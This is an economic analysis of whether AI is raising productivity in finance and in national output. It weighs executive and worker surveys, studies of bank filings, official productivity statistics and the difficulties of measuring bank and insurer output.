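If the implied gain is a little above 2% and employment falls by 1.2%, more than half of the gain would come from doing the same business with fewer people. This comparison is rough because the employment figure gives more weight to large firms, which plan deeper cuts. In their written answers, finance executives also mentioned AI replacing a role more often than improving one, which was true in only three of the thirteen sectors.

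### What these gains would add to national growth

Multiplying the implied gains by each group's share of US GDP gives a contribution to national growth in percentage points.

| | Share of GDP | With a gain of 0.8% (2025) | With a gain of 2% (expected for 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance alone | 8% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Five most exposed industries | 25% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The 0.8% gain in finance is in the middle of the 0.4% to 1.4% a year range that the OECD's inputs imply. A 2% gain is above that range, but finance would need to gain 6.25% a year, more than three times as much, to add 0.5 percentage points to growth by itself.

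The calculation assumes that value added per worker rises as fast as revenue per worker. Value added would rise faster than revenue if firms bought no more from their suppliers as revenue grew, and more slowly if they spent heavily on AI subscriptions. The figures for the exposed group also assume that software firms, telecoms companies and law offices gain as much as finance. The survey cannot confirm this, because its closest category also contains hospitals, schools and estate agents.

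Another assumption is that the average surveyed firm represents an industry in which a few giant banks do much of the business. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, points out that large national estimates implicitly assume that firms that adopt AI later or have less suitable work will gain as much as early adopters. If they gain less, the estimates are too high. Agyekum has built a method to test for this in Canada, but has so far applied it only to simulated data. About four in ten Canadian finance and insurance firms reported using AI in 2026. To keep growth higher, firms must also make new gains every year.

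The survey's results for the whole economy give reason to doubt the size of its estimates for finance. With weights for firm size and industry, the implied gain across all sectors was 0.6% in 2025 and 1.9% in 2026. If those gains held nationally, AI would add 1.9 points to US productivity growth in 2026, which is well above the 1.3 points at the top of the OECD's range and would nearly double the growth rate of recent years. Executives are probably too optimistic about 2026, or much of their extra revenue comes from raising prices and taking customers from each other. Either problem would also affect the estimates for finance, so 0.06 and 0.16 are more likely to be too high than too low.

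Even if the survey is right, finance would account for only about a tenth of the national gain, close to its share in the OECD scenarios where all industries adopt AI at the same rate.

### Most firms report no effect yet

A larger survey from the same months gives much lower numbers. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms over the past three years. The US, UK and German central banks helped recruit the executives, and Macquarie University ran the Australian survey. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defined as the volume of sales per employee. The average gain was 0.29% over the whole three years.

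US executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported a gain of less than 0.3%. Even if all of it came in 2025, it would be less than half of the 0.6% that the Duke survey implies for that year alone. The difference is hard to explain, because the surveys overlapped in time and share two authors' institutions, including the Atlanta Fed. The answer ranges are unlikely to be the reason, since Yotzov and colleagues record any gain below 5% as 2.5%, which would tend to inflate small effects. The Duke panel may contain more firms with good experiences of AI. If the Duke figure for finance is too high in the same proportion, the gain in 2025 was at most about 0.4% and added about 0.03 points to US growth.

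The surveys also differ on expected gains. US executives in the larger survey expected AI to raise productivity by about 2.3% over the next three years, or less than 0.8% a year. The Duke executives' answers imply a gain of 1.8% in 2026 alone.

The larger survey also puts a rough ceiling on the gain in UK finance. Financial firms there are among the most likely to use AI, along with professional and scientific firms. The largest gains over the three years were 0.8% in information and communications and 0.5% in professional and scientific services, so finance cannot have gained more than 0.5%. Finance makes up 8.8% of UK output, so its gain added at most 0.015 percentage points a year to UK growth. In the opinion of the people who run the firms, then, high adoption in British finance has not yet brought an unusually large gain.

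Studies of euro area firms find that adopting AI does little by itself to raise productivity. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study that found no significant overall difference in productivity between firms that used AI and firms that did not. In technology sectors, however, firms that used AI were more likely to report higher productivity, even when they used it only lightly.

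Comparisons of users with non-users normally overstate a technology's benefits, because well-run firms tend to adopt it first. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms using AI were already larger and more productive than others. The lack of a difference between users and non-users in the euro area, despite this bias, suggests that the average effect there is still very small.

The most likely reason is that few firms use AI intensively. Lane reports that in the ECB's survey of firms in late 2025, employees at two thirds of firms used AI, but only 7% of firms used it significantly. *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?* (Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia, 2026) also describes the intensive use that could raise national output as rare.

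### What workers report

Workers report much larger effects than executives do. The three hours a week that Vujčić said AI saves come from the 2026 results of the ECB's monthly survey of about 20,000 people in 11 euro area countries. Only 48.8% of workers both use AI and save time with it, so the ECB's economists put the saving at about 3.8% of all hours, as Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports.

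That 3.8% is based on the median user, and the average could be higher because a small group of workers reported very large savings. It is close to the 3.3% that UBS reports for its own staff.

The ECB's published results do not separate finance from other industries, but they show which uses of AI save the most time. People who use AI to write or correct code save almost eight hours a week, although only about 8% of workers do this. Data analysis and automating routine tasks also save a lot of time. Research, writing and editing are much more common uses but save less. A bank with many programmers and data analysts could therefore gain more than the average employer, while one whose staff mostly draft emails and look things up would gain less.

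German executives reported a productivity gain from AI of less than 0.3% over three years, which is less than a tenth of the share of working time that euro area workers say they save. The surveys cover different populations and took place a few months apart, but timing can explain only part of the gap. Workers may overestimate their savings, since few people measure how long a task would have taken without AI. Alternatively, much of the time they save may not lead to more output.

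### AI-intensive companies on the stock market

Lane also found that, among large listed companies in Europe, those in AI-intensive sectors have had faster revenue growth and higher operating margins and earnings per share since January 2023 than those in other sectors. This lead shrinks substantially when financial institutions are left out.

The comparison doesn't establish that AI has helped banks and insurers more than other companies, because it sorts companies by sector and counts a bank as AI-intensive whether or not it uses the technology. Higher interest rates are a simpler explanation for the finding. The ECB raised its deposit rate from below zero in mid-2022 to 4% in September 2023, and banks earned far more on their loans as a result. Interest rates could distort the results of any study that uses banks' profits to measure the effects of AI.

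### Two studies of US financial companies' filings

Kikuchi (2026) estimates in *The Innovation Tax* that adopting generative AI lowers a US bank's return on equity (its profit divided by its shareholders' capital) by 4.3 percentage points. The drop is 5.2 points for small banks and 1.3 for large ones. Kikuchi interprets this large overall drop as the cost of installing AI before the benefits arrive.

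The method, called synthetic difference-in-differences, compares banks that adopted AI with a weighted mix of banks that did not. The weights make the two groups' profits follow similar paths before 2023. Any gap that opens afterwards is supposed to be the effect of AI. In a large sample with a good measure of adoption, this could support a causal conclusion.

The study begins with 809 institutions, but its main estimate uses a very small sample of 10 adopters and 36 other banks, and its result for large banks depends on four adopters. A bank counts as an adopter once its regulatory filings mention any term on a list that includes "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor" as well as "ChatGPT". Kikuchi reports similar results with stricter definitions, but these still measure what banks write about AI.

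The timing of the changes also contradicts the conclusion. Adopters were already less profitable than the comparison group before they first mentioned AI, and the gap was widening. If the method worked, there would be no gap beforehand. In the quarter of the first mention, adopters' relative return on assets rose from about −0.1% to +0.3%, but it would have fallen if AI were costly to install. The chosen starting date, the first quarter of 2023, was also when Silicon Valley Bank failed and depositors fled many regional banks, which could easily have affected ten banks differently from the other 36.

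The estimated cost is also implausibly large. The study estimates that annual profit falls by 0.46% of assets. For the median bank in the data, with assets of $5.8 billion, that is about $27 million, or some 40% of its profit. By comparison, the median firm with at least 500 employees in the Duke survey planned to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026. The study does not establish that banks are paying for AI before they benefit from it, though they may well be. It also measures profitability rather than output per worker.

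Yu and Li (2026), in *From Clerks to Agentic AI*, looked at measures closer to productivity. They counted words about AI and automation in the annual filings of Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, BNY Mellon, State Street and S&P Global from 2015 onwards. They tested whether each company's results changed as it wrote more about AI, after removing fixed differences between companies and changes common to all five in a given year. When a company wrote more about AI, its revenue per employee tended to be lower, but its assets under management per employee tended to be higher. Labour costs per employee did not clearly change.

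Yu and Li describe these results as associations from a pilot study and make no causal claim. The study has only around 50 observations, from five companies over about a decade. When share prices rise, a fund manager's assets grow much more than those of a bank that mostly makes loans. Investors have also moved money into index funds, which charge very low fees, so a manager can look after more assets and earn less from each dollar. Either trend could produce the pattern without AI. Most of the period came before ChatGPT, so the study is largely about older machine learning and automation software.

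### Experiments on work that banks also do

Experiments give the strongest evidence that AI raises productivity, because researchers can compare people who have the tool with similar people who do not. Lane cites an experiment in which access to ChatGPT cut the time for mid-level professional writing tasks by 40%, equivalent to 67% more tasks an hour. Quality also rose by 18%, and less able workers benefited most.

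Lane also cites a study of more than 5,000 customer support agents, who resolved 15% more issues per hour after their company introduced an AI assistant. The company was a software firm, not a financial one, and it introduced the tool in stages instead of assigning it at random. Still, comparing agents who had the tool with agents still waiting for it provides far stronger evidence than any comparison of bank filings.

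Both kinds of work are common in finance. Credit analysts write reports, and banks employ thousands of people to answer customers' questions. But a credit report must also be correct, and someone has to check it before the bank lends, so 67% is too high for the whole process. On the other hand, the age of the technology would lead the studies to understate current gains, since the writing experiment used an early version of ChatGPT and the customer support tool ran on an even older model.

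The Duke survey is more recent, but it records executives' opinions about financial work instead of measurements. At the end of 2025, executives rated how helpful AI had been for 18 business tasks, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (moderately helpful) to 2 (very helpful). Baslandze and colleagues report averages of 0.88 for financial planning and decision-making and 0.83 for budgeting and forecasting, but only about 0.45 for tax strategy and for mergers and acquisitions. Finance departments in all kinds of firms do these tasks, many of which resemble work that banks do for clients. Even the highest average of the 18, 0.95 for marketing and product development, was slightly below moderately helpful.

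## Do official statistics show the gains, and can they measure what a bank produces?

US productivity has grown faster since 2023 than it did over the previous two decades, but little of the improvement comes from banks and insurers in official statistics. More of it comes from investment, heavier use of existing staff and equipment, and technology companies. The figures for finance are also harder to trust than those for most industries, because statisticians must estimate much of what a bank produces from interest rates and account balances.

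### Productivity growth since 2023

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter alone. One strong quarter means little, because year-over-year growth hardly changed. In the previous quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of only 1.4%, but its growth over the year to that quarter was 2.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

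Longer averages are more useful. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, splits the growth of US business output per hour into its sources. Output per hour grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% from 1996 to 2004. Total factor productivity (TFP), one of those sources, grew 0.7% a year in the recent period, compared with 0.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 2% from 1996 to 2004.

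Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for only about 0.2 points of the 1-point acceleration since 2022. Capital investment and more intense use of workers and equipment account for around 0.6 points. Together they contributed 1.3 points a year to growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. The remaining 0.2 points or so come from a more skilled and experienced workforce.

The timing of the productivity pickup also makes AI less likely to be its main cause. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the forces behind the pickup were probably at work before generative AI spread. They still expect AI to have large effects eventually.

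Europe had no comparable pickup in productivity. Output per hour rose by 0.9% in the euro area between the end of 2019 and mid-2024, against 6.7% in the United States, according to the European Central Bank's *Economic Bulletin* in 2024. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK government's official forecaster, lowered its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. British figures are also unusually uncertain because the estimates of hours worked rely on a household survey, and so few households were responding that the statistics office suspended the survey's results for a time in 2023.

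Official productivity figures for finance and other industries are annual and appear more than three months after the year ends, so the Chicago Fed built its own quarterly data for 87 US industries. Output figures come sooner. Real gross output in finance and insurance, which includes the value of services bought from other industries, rose 3.5% during 2025, according to *Gross Output by Industry* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. It had grown about 1.9% a year from 2017 to the end of 2024. Output growth has sped up, but this series does not count hours worked, so it cannot show whether productivity growth has too.

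### How much is the business cycle?

Productivity can rise because people work harder, with no change in technology. Suppose storm damage brings the claims office 6% more claims, and its employees process all the claims in their usual 400 hours by skipping breaks. Labour productivity and measured TFP both rise by 6%, then fall back when the rush ends.

The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series tries to remove this effect, using a method by the economists Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball. Nobody records how hard people work, but firms do record hours. A firm that needs more from its existing staff will usually lengthen their hours and push them harder at the same time, so changes in hours per worker serve as a clue to changes in effort and in how long machines run each week. The estimated change in this *utilisation* is then subtracted:

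*Adjusted TFP growth = measured TFP growth − growth in utilisation*

The table gives the results as annual rates of growth, with the average for the four quarters in the last column.

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Year to Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| TFP | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | −0.3% | 1.1% |
| Utilisation | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
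| Adjusted TFP | 2.4% | 0.3% | −2.1% | −2.2% | −0.4% |

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (May 2026), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey used an earlier release of this series to argue that the recent rise in productivity was weak. He compared headline labour productivity growth of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025 with growth of 0.2% over the year on the adjusted measure.

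Frey's comparison exaggerates the role of the business cycle. He describes the 0.2% figure as labour productivity growth, but the series he links to measures total factor productivity (TFP). Moving from headline labour productivity to adjusted TFP removes the effects of new equipment and a more skilled workforce as well as the effect of harder work. He also compares a single quarter's annualised rate with growth over a whole year.

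A fairer test subtracts only the change in utilisation from labour productivity growth. For the year to mid-2026, that leaves 2.0% − 1.5% = 0.5%. Frey's conclusion therefore still holds, and the later data strengthen it, because adjusted TFP went from slight growth to a fall of 0.4%.

A single year of this series is still weak evidence. Adjusted TFP growth swung from 2.4% to −2.2% within four quarters. The technology in use across an economy does not improve and then deteriorate that fast, so much of the swing must be error in the estimates of effort or in the output data. Li's figure of 0.7% a year since 2023, which also excludes utilisation, is a better guide, and it points to a small improvement on the previous two decades.

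Weak TFP early in an investment boom would also have a precedent. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that labour productivity began to pull ahead of adjusted TFP around mid-1996, as it has again recently. Its statistical model assumes that the economy alternates between long periods of high and low productivity growth, and estimates the probability of being in each. With data to the end of 2025, the probability of a high-growth period was 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on adjusted TFP. With data only up to 1997, the model's results were also inconclusive, although the boom had already begun. The recent pattern could fit either the start of an AI boom or an investment wave that never pays off.

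#### Demand from the AI boom

The boom in AI spending can raise output without making anyone more efficient. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated the boom's effect with the economic model that the Federal Reserve uses for policy analysis. He entered the rise in data centre spending above its earlier trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. About three quarters of that extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to US GDP, so he estimated that the buildout alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The estimate rose to about 0.6% when he included the stock market boom, which makes households richer and more willing to spend.

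Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The demand he measures reached an economy already close to full employment, so firms probably met some of it by working people and machines harder. That demand cannot explain all of the recent rise in utilisation, because utilisation rose 1.5% in a single year, while Furman's 0.6% has built up since 2024.

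### Which industries produced the growth?

If AI were behind the pickup in productivity growth, the industries that use it most should have contributed most. Li compared each industry's contribution to national productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 with its contribution from 2006 to 2019. Of the four industries with the highest AI adoption (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services contributed noticeably more than before.

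In a Kansas City Fed bulletin, *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) used the Chicago Fed's quarterly data and got a somewhat different list. The four largest contributors from mid-2022 to mid-2025 were retail, information, professional services and real estate, and their contributions averaged almost double those of the 2010s. Information does better here than in Li's comparison, probably because the periods differ. Finance is not among the leaders in either study.

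Growth was also concentrated in certain industries. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by their contribution to growth and added up the contributions, starting with the lowest. The lowest-ranked industries, which make up 64% of the economy, made no net contribution, so the remaining 36% accounted for all 2.5 points of annual growth.

They then compared each industry's productivity growth with the share of its firms that said they used AI. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, productivity growth was about 2 points higher. But adoption accounts for only about a fifth of the differences in productivity growth between industries, and industries that were already growing fast may have been quicker to try AI. Adoption explained less than 3% of the differences in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution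 rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers used AI less.

#### Morgan Stanley's 83%

The most striking result in favour of AI comes from economists at the investment bank Morgan Stanley. In November 2026 they reported that 12 of 64 industries, those highly exposed to AI, accounted for 2.0 percentage points of the 2.4% growth in US output per employee over the year to mid-2026, or 83%, according to Eastmoney's *海外研选日报1109* (2026), a Chinese digest of bank research. Output per employee rose 6.8% in those industries and 0.8% in industries with medium exposure, and fell 0.7% in those with low exposure.

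An earlier version of the analysis, in *AI and the Economic Transition* (Gapen, Coffin and colleagues, 2026), covers 2025. The table combines the two versions, in percentage points. The rows are only roughly comparable because official GDP figures were revised between May and November.

| Year to | Highly exposed industries | All other industries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
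| End of 2025 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Mid-2026 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The total is the same in each row because the contribution from other industries fell by as much as the contribution from exposed industries rose. AI-exposed industries can therefore account for a rising share of growth without national growth accelerating.

Morgan Stanley's economists are also more careful about the cause than some accounts of their work. Gapen and colleagues found the clearest output gains in AI-related industries and thought they probably reflected capital deepening. The November note likewise attributed the acceleration mainly to output connected with investment in AI infrastructure, and warned against crediting it to businesses that had reorganised their work around AI. *The uncomfortable truth about AI and the American worker* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, however, presented the 2025 result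 as evidence that AI was making workers "dramatically more productive". An industry's exposure to AI does not show that its workers use it, and many of the exposed industries also sell AI or the computing power it runs on.

If a company that rents out computing power fills a second hall with servers and needs only a few more technicians, its output per employee might almost double. Most of that rise is capital deepening, since the company has paid for twice as many machines. The employees' work may be no more efficient, and a bank that rents those servers gains nothing until it does something useful with them.

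Gapen and colleagues at Morgan Stanley estimate that productivity gains from AI added 0.1 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2025, far less than the 1.7 points that highly exposed industries contributed. They forecast that these gains will add 0.2 points in 2026 and 0.25 in 2027.

#### Finance's part in it

Securities trading, insurance broking and lending are among the most exposed industries in Morgan Stanley's classification, which uses different scores from the OECD's. The published contributions are for exposure groups, not single industries, so finance's contribution can only be estimated roughly. Real value added in finance rose 5.7% over the same year to mid-2026. If employment was flat, output per employee rose by about as much, and finance, at 8% of GDP, would have contributed about 0.45 points. That is less than a quarter of the exposed group's 2.0 points and leaves about 1.5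 for the group's other industries, including software and data processing.

Even 0.45 points would be a large contribution, close to the 0.5-point target used earlier. But some of it would have come without AI, because output per hour in finance was already growing 2.2% in 2024. Executives expected AI to add about 2% to revenue per worker in 2026, which would account for about a third of the 5.7%.

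The details within finance fit this reading. In securities trading, output and employment rose together, as they would when markets are busy. Employment at lenders weakened, but Morgan Stanley's economists pointed to the poor housing market as a possible reason. Data processing and software looked more like industries replacing people, because output grew quickly while job losses accelerated. All these figures need caution because output per employee rises when people work longer hours, even if they produce no more per hour.

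US national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so government statisticians Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, estimated its effect indirectly from industry data. Their main model associates AI with higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but the results became less robust when they changed the assumption about when AI became widespread. AI's effect on industry statistics is apparently still small enough that the choice of date matters.

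### Exposed industries across 56 economies

Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in growth from 2022 to 2023 across 16 industries and 56 economies. Their study, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, comes from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. Finance, education and information had the highest exposure scores, and farming, transport and construction had the lowest.

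The method compares differences in growth between industries across countries. If AI raises growth, finance should outgrow transport by more in a country well prepared for AI, such as Denmark, than in a less prepared one, such as Greece. Gambacorta and colleagues measured preparedness with an International Monetary Fund index that covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. They also removed each country's average growth and each industry's average growth worldwide, so that a strong year for Denmark or for finance everywhere could not produce the result by itself.

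The study found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the index widened the gap between a highly exposed industry and a barely exposed one by about 2 percentage points. For finance, that would be a very large gain in a single year.

The faster growth of office-based industries in well-prepared countries in 2023 is too large to be mostly due to AI. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so firms had only about a year to use it. Even looking back over the three years to early 2026, executives in four countries put AI's average effect on their firm's productivity at 0.29%. Well-prepared countries are mostly rich, and they differed from the others in many ways in 2023, including how strongly they recovered from the pandemic and how much high energy prices hurt their factories. Any of these differences could have helped office-based industries outgrow the rest.

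The study also measures growth in real value added, which can come from hiring. Its method removes changes common to an industry across all countries, so it can only detect whether AI helped exposed industries more in some countries than in others, and it gives no estimate of AI's overall effect on finance.

Using 2023 as the test year for finance is also a problem because central banks had just raised interest rates steeply, and interest rates directly affect the official measure of what banks produce.

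### How statisticians measure a bank's output

Banks charge no fee for many of their services and recover the cost through interest. A customer with a free current account gets payment services, statements and fraud protection, and pays for them by accepting a low interest rate on the balance. Statisticians estimate the value of such services in the national accounts as *financial intermediation services indirectly measured* (FISIM).

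The estimate needs a *reference rate*, an interest rate that includes no charge for banking services, such as the rate at which banks lend to each other. Borrowers pay more than the reference rate, and statisticians treat the difference as a fee for arranging and managing the loan. Depositors receive less, and the difference counts as a fee for looking after their accounts:

- *Service to borrowers = loans × (loan rate − reference rate)*
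- *Service to depositors = deposits × (reference rate − deposit rate)*

Suppose a bank has 100 in loans at 6% and 100 in deposits at 1%, and the reference rate is 3%. Its borrowers pay 3 a year for services and its depositors pay 2, so its estimated output is 5. The central bank then raises interest rates by 2 points, and the bank charges 2 points more on loans but leaves its deposit rate unchanged, as many banks did in 2022 and 2023.

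| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loan rate | 6% | 8% |
| Reference rate | 3% | 5% |
| Deposit rate | 1% | 1% |
| Service to borrowers | 3 | 3 |
| Service to depositors | 2 | 4 |
| Estimated output | 5 | 7 |

The bank's output at current prices has risen by 40%, although it has the same customers, loans and accounts, and the same employees doing the same work. If the depositors are households, the extra 2 counts as consumer spending and raises GDP at current prices. If they are businesses, it counts as a cost to them, so their value added falls by 2 and GDP does not change.

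A financial crisis can also raise banks' measured output. Britain's financial sector recorded its fastest growth in nominal value added in the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers failed (Haldane, Brennan and Madouros, 2010, *What is the contribution of the financial sector*). Lenders feared defaults and charged more above the reference rate, and the national accounts recorded much of the increase as banking services.

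#### From current prices to real output

Productivity statistics use real output, so in principle the 40% rise should count as a higher price for the same services. But price is hard to separate from quantity because banking has no obvious unit of output. *Real Output of Bank Services* (Inklaar and Wang, 2013) explains that US statistics relied on counts of activities, such as loans and transactions, while European statistics relied on the inflation-adjusted value of loans and deposits.

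The European approach can count a rise in house prices as growth in banking output. Suppose a bank has 1,000 mortgages averaging €200,000, and a year later the average is €212,000 while general prices have risen 2%. The bank's measured output grows by 3.9%, even though it still manages 1,000 mortgages. Measuring output by counts avoids this error, but a simple renewal can then count for as much as a loan that took weeks of investigation.

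Interest rates can also affect real output through the weights that statisticians use to combine different services. In the example, services to depositors made up 40% of output before the rate rise and 57% after it. If the volume of deposit services grows 5% and lending does not grow, total output rises 2.0% with the old weights and 2.9% with the new ones, so the central bank's rate rise adds about 0.9 percentage points to measured growth.

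Payment for risk also distorts measured bank output. Part of the 3 points that borrowers pay above the reference rate compensates the bank's investors for possible losses, and bearing that risk takes no staff time. *The Value of Risk* (Basu, Inklaar and Wang, 2011) estimated that the US accounts overstated bank output by 21% between 1997 and 2007 because they included this compensation. *Bank Output Measurement in the Euro Area* (Colangelo and Inklaar, 2012) matched the reference rate to the riskiness of each kind of loan and deposit, and estimated that euro area bank output was 24% to 40% below the official figures.

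#### Insurance and trading

Statisticians measure an insurer's output as its premiums plus the income it earns by investing policyholders' money, minus the claims it expects to pay. They subtract claims because the insurer will pay most of the premiums back as claims, and add investment income because it lets the insurer charge lower premiums. An insurer with 100 in premiums, 5 in investment income and 80 in expected claims has an output of 25. Statisticians use expected rather than actual claims because a hurricane would otherwise make the industry's measured output collapse when its employees were busiest.

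AI could distort this measure by catching more fraud. Suppose expected claims fell from 80 to 78 while premiums stayed the same. Output at current prices would rise from 25 to 27, or 8%. Once competition forced premiums down by 2, output would return to 25, even though honest policyholders would pay less for the same cover. The accounts could record that benefit only if the price index for insurance reflected the lower price of cover.

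Brokers and fund managers charge visible fees, so their output at current prices is easy to add up. It is again harder to tell whether a rise in fees reflects higher prices or more output. A manager who charges 0.5% of assets earns 20% more when share prices rise 20%, without doing more work. US price statistics count that as a rise in the price of fund management, so it should not raise real output. More trades do raise real output, so a surge in trading can raise output per hour, as it did in the late 1990s.

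The AI boom can raise measured productivity in finance even if no bank uses AI. Furman calculates that seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Busy trading in such shares raises the measured output of brokers and dealers, but that increase would fade if investors lost interest.

### Which way does the error run?

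Official statistics should capture labor savings from AI reasonably well, provided that the survey of hours is sound. If a bank handles the same number of loans and accounts in fewer hours, measured productivity rises.

Improvements in the service itself are much easier to miss. If AI cuts the time to approve a mortgage from ten days to one, the bank has still made one mortgage of the same size. An app that answers questions at midnight or blocks a fraudulent payment may add nothing to a count of transactions. Banks that use the time AI saves to improve service, rather than to cut jobs or do more business, could therefore show no productivity gain. This problem may matter more for AI than it did for earlier office machines, because improving customer service is one of AI's main uses in banking.

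Some of these hidden gains reach GDP through other industries. When a faster loan decision lets a builder start work a week earlier, or a better payment system saves a shop an hour of bookkeeping, the improvement appears in the productivity of construction or retail. The error then understates finance's contribution but not national growth. GDP omits only the improvements in services to households and foreign customers.

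Official statistics can also overstate what banks produce, because they can count rising property values, payment for risk and wide interest margins as output. They probably overstated finance's growth before 2008, when balance sheets were growing quickly. Silvana Tenreyro, then a member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, showed in a 2018 lecture that finance and manufacturing accounted for most of Britain's later productivity slowdown. Some of the slowdown in finance may appear in the statistics only because the earlier growth was overstated.

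For 2025 and 2026, the two kinds of error work in opposite directions. Better service has probably gone uncounted, while heavy trading has made finance look more productive than its ordinary business would justify. It is uncertain which error is larger, but the uncounted gains would have to be enormous to change the result for national growth. Statisticians also struggled to value cash machines, online banking and mobile apps, so missed improvements affect the comparison with the past only if they are larger now. If the national accounts left out an extra 2% a year of improvement in financial services, and all of it went to households, US growth would be understated by 0.16 percentage points a year, less than a third of the 0.5-point target.

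## Why can gains inside firms fail to raise national output?

A bank can become more productive while its industry and its country produce no more than before. Its gain may come out of a competitor's revenue, or the people it no longer employs may not find other work. An industry whose prices fall can also shrink as a share of the economy, so its later gains add less to growth.

### Gains at a rival's expense

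Two banks in a town each have 100 employees and sell 1,000 mortgages a year. The first buys an AI tool that spots households about to move and sends them an early offer, and it wins 100 customers from the second. Mortgages per employee rise by 10% at the first bank and fall by 10% at the second, but together they still sell 2,000. If the second bank buys the same tool and wins those customers back, each sells 1,000 mortgages again, but the industry's value added has fallen by the price of two software subscriptions.

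Surveys of executives can overstate growth when one firm's gains from AI come at a competitor's expense. Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to win business from a rival of the same size. Its finance chief credits AI with 10% more revenue. The rival's finance chief sees a bad year, probably blames the housing market, and answers that AI had no effect. The two answers average to a 5% gain, but the industry's actual gain is zero.

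Winning customers from a rival helps the economy if the winner does the work with fewer people. Suppose one bank handles 100 mortgages per employee and another handles 50, and each has 1,000 mortgages. Together they need 30 employees. If 500 mortgages move to the more efficient bank and both adjust their staff, the same 2,000 mortgages need only 25 employees. The industry's productivity rises by 20%, although neither bank has become more efficient. This gain depends on the slower bank cutting staff as it loses business.

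Securities trading firms often compete on speed. A trader who reacts to news a few millionths of a second before everyone else can buy from someone whose price is out of date, and the trader's profit is that person's loss. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied these races in London Stock Exchange records for *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). The races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and the sums at stake came to around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. That equals only about 0.2% of the value added of US finance, so races for speed can explain very little of any missing growth. AI that uncovers new information about companies is more useful than AI that speeds up trading, because it could help investors put money into better companies.

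Fraud is a similar contest. Suppose criminals steal $100 million a year from a bank's customers. AI helps them write convincing messages and imitate voices, which would double the thefts, but the bank's own AI blocks half of them. The bank can truthfully report that AI saved $100 million, because customers would have lost $200 million if only the criminals had AI. But customers still lose as much as they did the year before, and the bank spends more on software. Economic growth is measured against the previous year, so this saving does not count towards it.

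### Savings kept as profit

A bank that cuts its costs may keep the saving instead of lowering its prices. Keeping the saving does not by itself reduce national output, because value added includes both profit and wages. If the claims office settles its 1,000 claims with two fewer employees and the owner keeps their wages as profit, the office's value added is still $40,000 a week.

If a firm keeps the savings from AI instead of cutting its prices, customers have no new reason to buy more, and businesses that use its services don't get lower costs. The money goes to shareholders, who usually spend a smaller share of extra income than employees do. Profits that go to foreign shareholders count in GDP but not in residents' income. Philippon found that the unit cost of US finance barely changed in about 130 years, which is a reason to doubt that customers will get most of the gain.

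### Slow adopters

An industry's productivity gain is the average over all its firms, including those that never use AI. The six largest US banks have 1.09 million employees, equal to about 16% of jobs in US finance. If all six became 20% more productive and no other firm changed, productivity would rise once, by roughly 3% in the industry and about 0.3% nationally. Even these estimates are probably too high, because many of those employees work abroad.

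Competition should eventually force firms that lag behind to catch up or lose their customers. This can take a long time in banking, because many people keep the same current account for decades. In the OECD's 2024 work on AI, Filippucci and colleagues concluded that the national effect will depend mainly on how quickly firms adopt AI and how many industries benefit.

### The productivity J-curve

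Gains can also be slow to appear because firms must reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson make this argument in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A bank that adopts AI has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff and clean up its data. This work is an investment because it brings benefits for years, but statisticians mostly do not count it as one, although they do count computers and software.

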